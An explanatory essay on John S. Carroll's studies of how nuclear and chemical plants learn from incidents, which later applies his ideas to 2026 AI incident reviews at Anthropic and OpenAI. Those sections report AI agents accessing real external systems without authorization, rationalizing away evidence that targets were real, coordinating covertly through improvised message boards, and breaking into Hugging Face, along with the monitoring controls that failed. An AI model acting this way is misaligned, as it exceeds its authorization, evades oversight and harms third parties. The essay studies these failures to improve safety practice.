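# John S. Carroll on how organizations learn from incidents, and what his work suggests for AI developers

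## Carroll's plant studies and what he meant by a logic

John S. Carroll, a social psychologist and emeritus professor at the MIT Sloan School of Management, studies how organizations in hazardous industries learn from incidents. In an incident review, an organization investigates something that went wrong in its own operations and lists causes and corrective actions. Carroll's central argument, developed in nuclear and chemical plants, is that the assumptions people bring to a review largely determine what their organization can learn from it.

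Carroll holds a physics degree from MIT and a doctorate in social psychology from Harvard, according to his MIT Sloan faculty page, *John S. Carroll*. He gained access to plants through the MIT International Program for Enhanced Nuclear Power Plant Safety. *Organizational Learning at Nuclear Power Plants* (Carroll, Perin and Marcus, 1991) describes the first meeting of the programme's advisory panel, where 20 people from American plants and utilities met 14 faculty, research staff and students from MIT. Alfred Marcus proposed to measure how plant safety had improved during the 1980s, and Constance Perin proposed to study how work crosses functions, levels and shifts. Carroll chose to study safety-relevant incidents, particularly how each professional group in a plant holds part of the knowledge needed to analyse them.

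Carroll also worked inside plants. *Safety Culture as an Ongoing Process* describes a 1996 survey of one plant's engineering department by a team that included him as an outside consultant, and he had served on external review committees for other plants. This work gave him material that few academics see, but it means he sometimes studied practices he was helping to shape.

The programme looked at management because nuclear plants vary widely in safety and efficiency, even though a handful of manufacturers supply most of the world's reactors. Carroll and Cebon (1990) make this point in *The Organization and Management of Nuclear Power Plants*. They cite a six-country comparison in which American plants differed among themselves as much as plants in the other five countries did, so national regulation could not account for the variation. They concede that reactor design and industry structure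 have some effect, but attribute much of the remaining variation to how people organize and run the plants.

### Why plants must learn from small events

Most organizations can learn by trial and error. People try something and adjust when the result falls short of what they expected. In a nuclear plant, the error may be a serious accident, so trial and error is an unacceptable way to learn.

Carroll and Cebon set out three responses to the problem. Charles Perrow, who wrote *Normal Accidents*, thought it insoluble because a reactor is too complex for anyone to fully predict its behaviour, and its parts depend on one another so tightly that one failure quickly sets off others. Aaron Wildavsky, who wrote *Searching for Safety*, was more hopeful. He argued that people learn a great deal from minor mismatches between expectation and result, and pointed to technologies such as fuel pipelines,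 which once seemed very dangerous and now seem fairly benign. Regulators preferred to build a series of independent barriers, so that an accident would stay contained even if nobody completely understood the technology.

Carroll's later work builds on Wildavsky's position. Carroll (2004), in *Knowledge Management in High-Hazard Industries*, defines a precursor as an event that is necessary for a given accident but has not so far led to one. A plant has several layers of defence, and a precursor typically gets through one or two before another stops it. Each precursor therefore tests the defences without causing an accident. Several precursors together can get through every layer, as happened at the Three Mile Island reactor in 1979. By 2004 a typical nuclear plant formally identified more than 2,000 problems a year, and Carroll estimates that its staff would have ignored 90 per cent of them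 a decade earlier.

Recording so many problems does not guarantee that anyone will recognize the important ones. Carroll and Cebon had already observed that people detect a mismatch only when they have expectations to compare it with. An operator needs a working mental model of the plant to see that a reading is odd, and an operator with a poor model will miss the warning among all the other information. In 1990 they advised reducing the noise, for instance by clearing maintenance backlogs. Eight years later Carroll examined the expectations themselves.

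### The learning cycle and the logics behind it

Carroll (1998), in *Organizational Learning Activities in High-hazard Industries*, describes organizational learning as a cycle of observing, reflecting, creating and acting. People gather information about what happened, work out what it means, imagine and plan something different, and carry out the change. An incident review involves all four activities, usually performed by different people. An operator reports an odd event, investigators interpret it, someone drafts corrective actions, and a manager decides which to fund. At each step, the work passes to people who may understand the plant differently.

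Carroll uses "a logic" to mean the set of linked assumptions a group uses to make sense of events and decide what to do. The links matter as much as the assumptions. For example, a manager who believes that a plant is safe as long as everyone follows the procedures will look for a breach after an incident, will probably find one, and will order more training or closer supervision. Each step is reasonable given the one before it, and finding a breach seems to confirm the manager's original belief.

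Two of Carroll's examples come from senior managers. A station manager remarked that the practices that keep a plant safe "don't always make sense" to headquarters. This is plausible, because the benefit of a safe practice is often an accident that never happens, and budgets don't show it. A vice president feared chaos if people left their boxes, meaning the positions and duties the organization chart gives them. That fear is sensible for someone who thinks order depends on each employee keeping to a defined job, but it hinders any review of a problem whose causes lie in several departments.

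Carroll's later work connects this idea to Chris Argyris and Donald Schön's distinction between single-loop and double-loop learning. In single-loop learning, people adjust their actions to reach the same goal more reliably. In double-loop learning, they also identify and question the assumptions and values behind the goal. In *Learning From Organizational Experience*, Carroll, Rudolph and Hatakenaka (2002) imagine a factory whose staff visit another site and see similar machines running faster. If the staff go home and turn up the speed, that is single-loop learning. If they ask whether speed is what the factory lacks, and reorganize production as a result, they have begun double-loop learning. After a decade of research in nuclear and chemical plants, the three researchers reported that many plants were adept at single-loop learning but found it harder to challenge assumptions, which required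 unfamiliar analytical and social skills and unusual political support.

### Four groups on a grid

Carroll sorts logics along two dimensions. The first runs from anticipation, which means preventing foreseen problems by design and control, to resilience, which means coping with deviations as they arise. He takes both terms from Wildavsky. The second runs from concrete to abstract, depending on whether a group deals mainly with physical equipment and particular events or with figures, plans and general concepts.

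Carroll draws on the work of Edgar Schein, a colleague at MIT, to define the groups. Schein's 1996 article *Three Cultures of Management*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, divides every organization into three subcultures: operators, engineers and executives. Operators develop their culture locally, around the work. Engineers and executives share theirs with others in their occupation around the world, through similar education and careers, and Schein thinks this makes their assumptions more entrenched. Carroll adds a fourth group, which includes him, of social scientists and consultants who urge plants to become better at learning.

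| | Concrete | Abstract |
|---|---|---|
| **Anticipation** | Design engineers | Executives |
| **Resilience** | Operators | Social scientists and consultants |

The last of these placements is one that Carroll's text implies more than it states.

Design engineers think about how equipment might fail and try to build in a defence against each failure. They trust automatic routines more than human teams. During a landing at Seattle, Schein overheard two engineers telling each other that the cockpit crew was unnecessary. Engineers who think like this can overlook how much operators improvise to keep an imperfect design running. Their place in the concrete column is debatable, since Schein says that people choose engineering because it is abstract and impersonal. The label "concrete" fits the things engineers work on better than the solutions they admire.

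Executives also look ahead, but through budgets, targets and forecasts. Schein describes them as preoccupied with the organization's financial health, and notes that the basic work becomes harder for them to observe as they are promoted. An executive will quickly notice a cost overrun but may never hear that a cost cut has weakened a safeguard.

Operators deal with the plant as they find it on a given shift. They know that no set of rules covers every condition and that they will need one another when something unexpected happens. But what they know tends to stay with them. Carroll and his co-authors describe early nuclear plants that relied on the skill of craft workers to cope with surprises, while information rarely travelled beyond the work group and nobody paid much attention to minor problems at other plants.

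The advocates of learning attend to trust, communication and unspoken assumptions, which the other groups often neglect, but they are less good at saying what anyone should do. Carroll observes that words such as "culture" and "accountability" mean very different things to different professions, and a manager who hears that the plant has a cultural problem may have no idea what work to order.

Schein's story of a car company shows how differently two groups can interpret the same facts. A product development team had learned to reveal design problems as soon as they arose, instead of waiting until it had solutions. Senior managers saw the problems pile up, concluded that the team was out of control and ordered it to fix the situation. The team carried on as before and finished well ahead of schedule, at considerably lower cost. The managers took this as proof that their intervention had worked,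 and disbanded the team. They had enough information to reach a different conclusion, but they assumed that a well-run project has few visible problems.

Carroll thinks plants need both logics, anticipation and resilience. The nuclear industry has several times grown confident that it could foresee trouble, then met something new, such as stress corrosion cracking or the discovery of poor safety cultures. Resilience is also not the same as learning. In 2002, Carroll and his co-authors drew up a different table that crossed single- and double-loop learning with improvised and structured behaviour, and they put both resilience and anticipation in the single-loop half. People can improvise skilfully or plan carefully without questioning their assumptions. The three researchers call the dimensions of that table provisional, and the 1998 grid deserves the same caution.

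Carroll also acknowledges that the grid leaves out political logic, in which people reason about an incident according to who would gain or lose power, status or resources from a finding. Political logic would not fit in a fifth cell, because engineers, executives, operators and consultants can all reason this way. He later gave it more attention in two chapters published in 2018, which discuss the political approach to safety alongside strategic design and culture.

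### The hypothesis and the evidence for it

Carroll's central hypothesis follows from these differences. He expects more failures to learn from operating experience, more recurrent problems and more repeated crises where people have fragmentary, short-sighted and disparate understandings of how the work gets done. On this view, better learning requires ways to broaden the various logics and bring them together. For example, engineers who misunderstand a task might write a corrective action that operators find unworkable. The operators might then quietly work around it, and a year later the problem might return.

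Carroll's evidence for this hypothesis is limited. He studied the incident review programme of one nuclear plant and a training intervention at one chemical plant, using documents, interviews, observation and workshops. He had no comparison group, so he could not check whether plants whose staff share more of their understanding of the work have fewer repeat incidents. His material does support the more modest claim that groups within a plant reason differently about the same event, but it doesn't show whether those differences cause recurrent problems. Causation could run the other way, because a plant in constant trouble replaces its managers and reorganizes its departments, which may destroy whatever shared understanding its staff had.

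Carroll admits that he offers no deep theory of logics. Without such a theory, it is hard to say where one logic ends and another begins, or how much two groups' logics must differ before learning suffers.

The 1996 engineering survey suggests how this could be measured. Of 130 employees, 115 replied, and 37 per cent of them disagreed that their manager knew enough about their work and how it contributed to safety. That figure is close to a direct measure of the fragmentation Carroll had in mind, but he was wary of such figures. When 85 per cent agreed that too many people worried about blame for mistakes, he asked whether this pointed to a culture of blame, a culture of worry or simply too many mistakes. The team asked the engineers to help interpret the answers in group interviews and found, among other things, that people in the department did not understand safety in a consistent way.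 A single survey of one department cannot show whether such gaps predict incidents, but it suggests that a researcher could look for them in many plants and find out.

### Incident reviews at AI developers

An AI developer is a company that trains advanced AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Some of the incidents these companies review involve an agent, an AI model that carries out a long task by taking actions on computers. An agent might delete files that its user wanted to keep, or enter a system that its testers meant to make inaccessible. Staff then reconstruct what the agent did and what instructions and permissions it had, decide what caused the behaviour, and choose corrective actions, such as retraining the model, restricting its access or changing how they run tests. AI developers published several such reviews in 2026.

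The people in such a review, including researchers, software engineers, security staff and executives, also have different training and responsibilities, which is the main reason to think Carroll's ideas might apply. He developed those ideas in nuclear plants. Extending them to AI developers is an inference from his work, and he is not responsible for the conclusions.

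## How a review decides what caused an incident

Carroll's 1998 paper examines how one nuclear plant reviewed its incidents. The plant defined a root cause as the cause that, if corrected, would prevent the problem from recurring. Its investigators worked from a list of possible causes that had pages on the ways a component can fail and only a few entries on how people organize work. They recorded the result in a database that accepted one root cause per incident.

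The definition keeps attention on prevention, the list lets staff compare incidents, and a single entry is easy to count. But together they push investigators towards blaming a broken part or a person's mistake. The database will then list broken parts and mistakes as the causes of most incidents, and nobody will see a reason to add entries on the organization of work.

The definition also tends to fit several causes equally well. A serious incident usually requires several defences to fail at once, so correcting any one of them would have prevented it. The investigator therefore has to choose among the causes on other grounds.

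Carroll describes two habits that influence which cause people choose. "Root cause seduction" is the appeal of a single cause, which lets people feel that they understand an incident and can prevent a recurrence. In a solution-driven search, people look for causes they already know how to correct, so an investigator who can easily order retraining will tend to find a lack of training. Carroll and colleagues reported in 2002 that even the best plants struggled to get beyond equipment problems, human error and inadequate procedures. Investigators and managers seldom looked deeper, because they had no ready-made actions for deeper causes and no way to tell whether an action had worked.

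### What two investigations left out

In its report on an incident involving a pump, the plant blamed a foreman who had failed to verify the work. About a dozen employees discussed the same incident in a workshop and found six further causes in the way the plant organized its work. The foreman may well have made the mistake, but if the plant corrects only the foreman, the next foreman will work under the same conditions. The workshop doesn't prove that all six causes mattered. A dozen people looking for organizational causes will usually find some, and they can't test through discussion whether correcting those causes would prevent a repeat.

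Carroll and colleagues describe a second case, in which investigators noticed an organizational cause and then dropped it. Three electrical workers at a nuclear plant went to change light bulbs in a machine shop. One climbed onto the roof of a shed inside the building, a panel gave way, and he fell ten feet, breaking several bones and lacerating a lung. The investigators found that the supervisor had held no briefing and put nobody in charge, and that the workers had ignored rules on ladders and fall protection.

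The investigators also suspected a local culture of risk-taking. The most senior of the three had told the others they would love the job because it was "kind of tight up there", and the injured man, who had just joined the department, may have wanted to prove himself. But the report's conclusion cited only the failure of the employee, the employee in charge and the supervisor to follow the accident prevention manual, even though the investigators had found that the supervisor never appointed an employee in charge. The recommendations included a full-time safety post, more detailed guidelines on working at height, and counselling for everyone involved.

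Carroll and colleagues see some value in this review because it brought a work group's private habits into the open, where other departments could discuss them. But they classify it as single-loop learning because the plant tried to make people follow its existing rules without asking why experienced workers had found it normal to ignore them.

### Fixes that fail

A fix can also relieve a symptom quickly but have a slower side effect that brings the symptom back, and people respond by applying more of the same fix. Carroll uses this pattern, which the management writer Peter Senge called "fixes that fail".

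Maintenance errors can follow this pattern. After an error, managers add steps and checks to a procedure, and errors may fall for a while. But the longer procedure slows the work, the backlog grows, and mechanics start to hurry or skip steps that seem pointless. More errors follow, and managers add more steps. A review of any single error will find that someone departed from the procedure, which seems to justify tightening it again. Reviewers have to compare many incidents over a long period to see the loop.

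The chemical company Du Pont was spending more on maintenance than its competitors, yet its equipment was less reliable. When plants cut planned maintenance, more machines broke down, and the repairs took mechanics away from the remaining planned work. A team modeled this feedback loop on a computer and turned the model into an interactive game for plant staff. Players could see how a sensible saving in one department caused breakdowns later, which they could not have learned by tracing each breakdown to a failed part.

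Carroll concedes that fixing is often the right approach. It suits familiar problems that people can separate into parts and that are loosely coupled, meaning a change in one part does not quickly disturb the others. A worn seal is usually such a problem. A plant that records 2,000 problems a year also could not hold a workshop on each. But someone must decide whether a problem is simple before anyone has investigated it.

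### Four stages of learning

Carroll, Jenny Rudolph and Sachi Hatakenaka later arranged these ways of learning into four stages.

- In the **local** stage, skilled workers handle surprises themselves, and what they learn rarely leaves their group.
- In the **control** stage, which a later version of the model calls constrained, the organization relies on procedures, training and supervision, and treats incidents as departures from the rules.
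- In the **open** stage, people admit doubt and take an interest in views from other groups.
- In the **deep learning** stage, which has nothing to do with the machine-learning technique of the same name, people also have the skills to trace causes through the whole organization, and a range of actions for changing them.

Moving from the control stage to the open stage therefore depends largely on attitudes, such as curiosity and confidence that people can speak without being punished. Moving from open to deep learning also takes skill and resources. A plant could discuss its culture frankly for years without working out what to change.

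Carroll and colleagues offer the stages as a guide to analysis, not a rigid sequence, and illustrate them with three case studies from the nuclear and chemical industries. Any organization will show every stage in different departments and at different times. Three cases cannot establish that organizations generally pass through the stages in this order, but a reader can still use the model to ask whether a review's investigators looked only for broken rules or also questioned an assumption of their own, and whether they could explain how the organization had produced the conditions for the incident.

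### Anthropic's two accounts

Anthropic published two accounts of the same incidents in 2026, so readers can compare an early explanation with a later one. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' real systems, although Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation without internet access. Another company, Irregular, had built the test environments.

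The first account, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), appeared on July 30. Anthropic had begun searching 141,006 test runs a week earlier because OpenAI had just disclosed an incident of its own. It found three incidents and judged them closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not act as its developers intend. A misunderstanding with Irregular had left the internet connection open, and according to this account, the models mostly believed the real systems they reached were part of the exercise.

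Anthropic listed several contributing factors: nobody had properly checked the connections before testing, nobody was monitoring the runs live, and the instructions set no limits on where a model could look. It also wrote that both companies could have reviewed the records more thoroughly, and that one model, Claude Mythos 5, had gone to lengths that fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever it believed.

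On September 9 Anthropic published a longer assessment, which added a fourth incident and withdrew part of the July explanation. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on the basis of what Claude said it believed. It now identified two faults in the models' behaviour: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying on, and recklessness, a willingness to continue a task even when this could cause harm.

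In one experiment, researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the system outputs it had received during its incident, one at a time. The copies judged 79 per cent of the outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognized such evidence in its written reasoning for about 1 per cent of its actions. In another experiment, researchers replayed parts of the incident with added signs that the internet was real. The model mentioned that possibility more often but carried on about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that it had reached the public internet reliably stopped it from continuing by the same route.

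Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission. More signs that the company was real made almost no difference, but a notice forbidding access cut the share of replays in which the model acted against the target from about 69 to 23 per cent. The July report had already noted that the model knew its target was real. The experiments suggested that its mistake was about authorization, which calls for a different remedy from mistaking a real target for a simulated one.

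Anthropic then searched its training process for the origin of the biased reasoning. It found no single root cause, but it identified a decision that it now calls a mistake. While training Mythos 5, it had early versions of exercises that rewarded a model for accepting that a task was impossible instead of working around an obstacle. Staff doubted the quality of these exercises and had weak evidence that they made the model lazy. Anthropic trained one version of the model with the exercises and one without. The one without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, within the usual variation, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic chose it.

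Later experiments suggested that a broader set of such exercises reduces biased reasoning, and Anthropic concluded that removing them had probably contributed to Mythos 5's behaviour. The word "probably" is appropriate because the two versions also differed in how training penalized unnecessary questions, and because a remedy can work even if its absence didn't cause the original problem.

### Was the open connection the root cause?

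Anthropic said in September that the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. That makes the open connection a root cause by the plant's definition, and a reviewer whose database had room for only one cause could reasonably record it. Closing the connection is also easy to do and to verify, whereas nobody yet knows how to train a model that behaves well in every situation.

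According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on August 31, 2026, Mythos 5 also took unauthorized actions on the live internet in a separate incident, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so a mistaken connection could not explain its actions. A developer that had recorded only "open connection" as the cause of the first incidents would have learned little from them about this one.

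The move from the July account to the September one looks like a modest case of double-loop learning. Anthropic questioned its review's assumption that a model's stated reasons reveal what it believes. It also reconsidered a preference, writing that it would no longer accept that sort of compromise between alignment and usability as it trains more powerful models. The assessment reports that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant, an admission of doubt that fits Carroll's open stage.

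However, Anthropic's conclusions might have changed simply because it had better evidence, even if its staff reasoned about incidents exactly as before. The July report took a week, while the September assessment took several more and included experiments that nobody could have completed in the first few days. Published accounts are also a selective record of how a company learns, because the company writes them partly for customers, regulators and critics.

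### The misunderstanding with the evaluation partner

Neither account explains how the misunderstanding with Irregular arose. In July Anthropic used the word "misunderstanding" and said neither company had known about the open connection. In September it referred to a misconfiguration and concentrated on the models' behaviour. Both accounts leave out what each company thought the other had checked, and whose job it was to confirm that the environment was closed.

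The gap matters because neither company noticed the error for at least three months. The fourth incident happened in January, and its model used the same open route as a model in one of the incidents already reported, none of which happened before April. The model in the January incident also tried to abandon its task eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's own test software prevented it.

The August 31 post comes closest to an organizational explanation. Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. In April it had begun a company-wide security drive and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but this effort missed evaluations, especially those in third parties' environments. Anthropic also reported that by spring it was producing training environments faster than its systems could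 vet them. These findings help explain why nothing caught the error, but not how the two companies came to misunderstand each other.

In the same post, Anthropic says its internal security was not a contributing factor because the incidents took place in someone else's environment. That is true of its own networks, but Anthropic also decided which environments its security drive would cover, and an investigator using Carroll's approach would ask how it made that decision.

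Anthropic has since asked its testing partners to verify before every evaluation that the environment is closed, and to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of as claims about the environment. These measures may work whatever caused the misunderstanding. If each company assumed that the other was responsible for checking, clearly assigning the task should help. If people skipped the check because they were short of time, they could skip a newly required one too. The companies may know the cause, since Irregular was conducting its own investigation in July, but other developers can't learn from it through the companies' public accounts.

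### Cause lists for AI incidents

A better list of causes might prompt reviewers to ask questions they would otherwise miss. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) propose three categories. System factors come from how developers build an agent, including its training data, learning methods, standing instructions and surrounding software. Contextual factors come from the task, such as unclear instructions, faulty tools or misleading information. Cognitive errors are observable failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out an action. The researchers use "cognitive" as an analytic label and do not assume that agents think as people do.

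This scheme suits AI agents much better than a list of pump and valve failures does. Most of Anthropic's findings fit it easily, as one possible sorting shows.

| Finding about the 2026 incidents | Category in Ezell and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Instructions wrongly stated that there was no internet access | Contextual: information |
| Instructions set no limits on where to look | Contextual: task definition |
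| Mythos 5 explained away signs that systems were real | Cognitive: understanding |
| Training lacked exercises in accepting an impossible task | System: learning methods |
| Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood each other | None |
| Anthropic preferred the more usable version of Mythos 5 | None |

The last two findings concern organizations, and the scheme has no category for them. Ezell and colleagues cite an aviation scheme whose four levels include organizational influences and unsafe supervision, but they leave both out of the detailed list in their appendix. Their term "system factors" includes development decisions and could be stretched to cover a company's choices, but the entries describe what a choice did to the agent, not why people made it. The records they ask developers to keep, such as activity logs, system documentation and information about tools, would also be of little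 use in explaining a misunderstanding between two companies. Ezell and colleagues describe their categories as incomplete, so an organizational one would be a natural addition.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has proposed questions for investigators instead of a list of causes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarizes them. Investigators would establish which models misbehaved, under what conditions and with what safeguards, and whether the agents deceived people. They would then ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned remedies would address its causes. Answering the last question requires evidence that a convenient remedy matches the cause, which guards against a solution-driven search. The questions still centre on the model, but METR also wants investigators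 to be able to interview staff, from whom they could learn about a misunderstanding or a rushed decision.

The agreed scope of an investigation can exclude organizational causes. Redwood Research notes that its agreement with OpenAI limited its brief investigation of the company's July incident to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. The agreement did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards or OpenAI's own investigation were. A narrow scope has advantages, especially when the public needs basic facts quickly, but the absence of organizational findings does not mean there were none to make.

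Adding "organization" to a list would not be enough. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply lessons from industrial disasters to AI and warn against treating safety culture as a component that a company can install. They cite the sociologist Susan Silbey's observation that engineers often think of culture this way, like an operating system. In their view, culture grows out of an organization's history and distribution of power, and affects which safety actions people regard as legitimate. A company that diagnosed a "poor safety culture" and ordered a training course would be using the fixing approach on a problem it doesn't suit.

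Kroll and colleagues go further, arguing that much technical work on AI safety mistakes improvements in a model for safety. Anthropic's experiments are a reason not to take that argument too far. In 150 simulated runs based on the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent, against 33 per cent for its successor, Mythos 5.1. Anthropic cautions that the simulation probably inflates these rates. But the gap suggests that the model itself matters considerably, so a review that looked only at the organization would also miss something important.

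It is easier to accept their warning that staff can fill in documents afterwards to satisfy a requirement, instead of using them to work through a problem together. An entry that read "poor communication with partner" would add almost nothing to the word "misunderstanding". To be useful to another developer, the entry would have to record what each company believed the other had checked and who could have stopped the tests from starting.

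## How warnings pass, or fail to pass, between groups

In March 1979 a valve at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania stuck open and let out the water that covered the radioactive core. An indicator in the control room showed the position of the valve's switch but not of the valve itself, and the operators' training had cautioned them against overfilling the reactor. The accident destroyed a unit worth a billion dollars. Carroll uses the case because people in the industry already had the information to prevent the accident. Other plants had reported similar incidents, Three Mile Island had had repeated trouble with the same equipment, and critics had faulted the operators' training, but neither the plant nor the industry changed how it operated.

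One incident similar to the Three Mile Island accident happened in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the same kind of valve stuck open and operators cut back the emergency cooling water. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied both reactors, urged colleagues to send operators clearer instructions. The company had still not done so 18 months later, when the accident happened. Herman Dieckamp, president of the utility that owned Three Mile Island, later counted "the inadequacies of that experience feedback loop" among the accident's most significant lessons.

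The industry responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which identifies precursors and passes lessons and good practices to every American plant. Carroll notes that the companies also hoped to avoid further regulation. The World Association of Nuclear Operators does similar work internationally.

### Records and personal contacts

A reader can easily learn from a shared database that a certain valve tends to stick. It is harder to learn how another plant reorganized its maintenance, because much of that knowledge lies in the experience of the people who did it and depends on local conditions. Nearly every notice in the nuclear industry therefore names someone to contact, and Carroll compares the notice to an advertisement. Staff who want to adopt a practice call that person, visit the plant or invite its people over. Some work for a time at another plant or at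 INPO.

Carroll draws on research by Morten Hansen, who found that a wide circle of acquaintances helps people find new information but can slow the transfer of complex knowledge, which needs a closer relationship. An organization can also lose its contacts. Millstone, a nuclear station in Connecticut, withdrew from industry activities in the 1980s after building its third unit strained its finances. Carroll regards such withdrawal as one of the first cultural signs of trouble.

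Warnings can also fail to pass when people rely on contacts without good records. Anandayuvaraj, Lund and colleagues (2025), in *Learning From Software Failures*, interviewed ten engineers who write flight software at a national space research centre. They expected careful habits there, but the engineers described no formal process for drawing lessons from failures, and half said that nobody documented the lessons. Engineers with a problem asked one very experienced colleague. That colleague had added lessons to an internal wiki and used questionnaires to review failures, but few people read the wiki and nobody else mentioned the questionnaires. All ten engineers had seen the same kinds of failure recur.

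Five more interviews at other organizations had similar results. The sample is small, and two of the ten engineers co-wrote the study. Still, many incident reviewers at AI developers are software engineers, so their habits may be closer to those of the engineers in this study than to those of reactor operators.

### Six teams at a chemical plant

Warnings can also get lost between departments of the same plant. The organizational researcher Deborah Dougherty uses the term "thought world" for a group of specialists who share a body of knowledge and a sense of which facts matter. A maintenance crew and an operating shift may work on the same machine every day, yet each may fail to tell the other something it needs to know because it seems too ordinary to mention.

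Carroll's 1998 paper describes an attempt to bring such groups together at a chemical plant. About two dozen employees of different ranks and specialties spent two weeks on training and analysis. They formed six teams, and each took on a costly, recurring problem.

The teams used simple methods. They separated facts from beliefs, so an engineer who was sure how the night shift ran a machine might have to go and ask the night shift. They drew up "is/is not" lists, which compared the places and times where a problem occurred with similar ones where it did not. If one of two identical pumps keeps failing, for instance, the cause probably involves a difference in how people use or maintain them. The teams also asked "why" repeatedly, each time about the previous answer.

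The teams traced the problems, which had looked like equipment faults, to shifts and specialties that did not tell each other what they were doing.

In his 2004 chapter, Carroll describes a fire in a chemical plant's heater that shows how this can happen. The maintenance department had changed how it cleaned carbon residue out of the heater's tubes but never checked that the new method worked. Operators had raised the burner pressure to increase production. They had also changed the firing pattern, which moved the hottest spots away from the instruments meant to detect danger. Investigators concluded that the new firing pattern and residue left by the cleaning had together caused the fire. They recommended that the plant look for side effects before changing a process, and the plant introduced a procedure for doing so.

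The 1998 paper also includes a report that other plants improved before anyone had made a fix. This is plausible, because an operator who learns what the maintenance crew needs to know can start telling them the next day. But the evidence is very weak, because Carroll got the report second-hand and a plant is most likely to start such a programme after a bad period, when its results would probably have improved somewhat anyway.

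His later research in nuclear plants was less encouraging. Mixed investigation teams only partly bridged the differences between disciplines and ranks, and managers often did not participate fully in the teams.

### OpenAI's July 2026 incident

During internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026, agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated communicated with one another, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI described the incident on August 26 in a blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and a longer technical report. In *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, Sabin (2026) concluded from the report that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

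In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and gaining internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. On June 27, according to OpenAI's technical report, a security alert led responders to a test in which agents were using such a board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

On July 5, after an outage, responders discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service. The responders took the service offline, and over two days staff blocked the routes they knew about. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7. By July 8, agents had found another way onto the internet and built a new message board, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face.

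OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the July 5 response did not know about the message board or how much the agents' communication mattered. They closed a hole in a service, which fits the fixing orientation. That would have been a good remedy if the hole had been the whole problem, but the agents were also sharing what they found, so after losing one route they could search together for another.

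Describing this as a failure of two teams to talk would be too simple, because people responding to a security alert had identified the message board themselves by June 27, and eight days later the leaders of another security response still did not know about it. OpenAI has not explained why. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, objects that the technical report includes none of the reasoning of OpenAI's employees. Without it, outsiders cannot tell whether the on-call staff thought the behaviour was harmless or thought dealing with it was someone else's job.

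OpenAI and Hugging Face also took several days to connect what each knew. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on July 16. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19 a new alert led OpenAI to stop the tests. A day later its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and contacted Hugging Face again. The two companies realized that they were probably investigating the same incident only after they compared their findings.

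At least one warning did reach OpenAI's executives. The New York Times reported in September that two employees had told them, months before the incident, that they feared the company was not monitoring new models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time, according to the passage reproduced by Marcus (2026) in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*. The newspaper relied on the employees and on messages it had seen. If the employees' account is right, better communication would not have helped, because the executives understood the concern and put the schedule first.

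### What could have joined the knowledge at the time

After an accident, it is easy to see which observations mattered and to forget how they looked among everything else at the time. OpenAI seems to have been unsure how harshly to judge itself. It wrote in the blog post that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the technical report only that they "could have".

A shared log might have brought the earlier observations to the people who decided in early July to restart the tests, if responders had searched it for the affected service. But the team in May may have recorded a quirk of a model in training, while the responders in July were dealing with an outage and a break-in and might not have searched for the words the first team had used. OpenAI acknowledges that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that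 recognizing it can take specialists from several teams.

OpenAI would probably have done better to let the tests resume only after a specialist in model behaviour and the security staff had agreed on why the agents had acted as they did. The specialist would only have had to ask colleagues in July whether they had seen anything similar, and nobody would have needed to foresee the attack in May.

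Some of OpenAI's changes could have this effect. The company is writing rules on which behaviours staff must escalate, including unauthorized coordination between agents, and which teams must respond. It is clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Automated monitors that read models' written reasoning now page researchers and security engineers. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. It is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds.

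The 30-minute rule changes what happens when responders are unsure. On June 27 the test continued because the on-call staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule they would have had to show that the alert was false, and it was not. But the rule applies only to alerts the company ranks as most severe, and it doesn't give responders access to what another team saw a month earlier. The authority to approve a restart is more relevant to that problem. OpenAI's published plan does not name the people who will have that authority.

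OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. However, it improved the monitors used in its retrospective reviews knowing what had happened, so they may do less well on behaviour nobody has seen before.

### Learning between AI developers

OpenAI disclosed its models' involvement on July 21. Two days later, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests and began the search that uncovered its own incidents. The two affected organizations it could reach had not noticed anything. Anthropic urged other developers to run similar searches.

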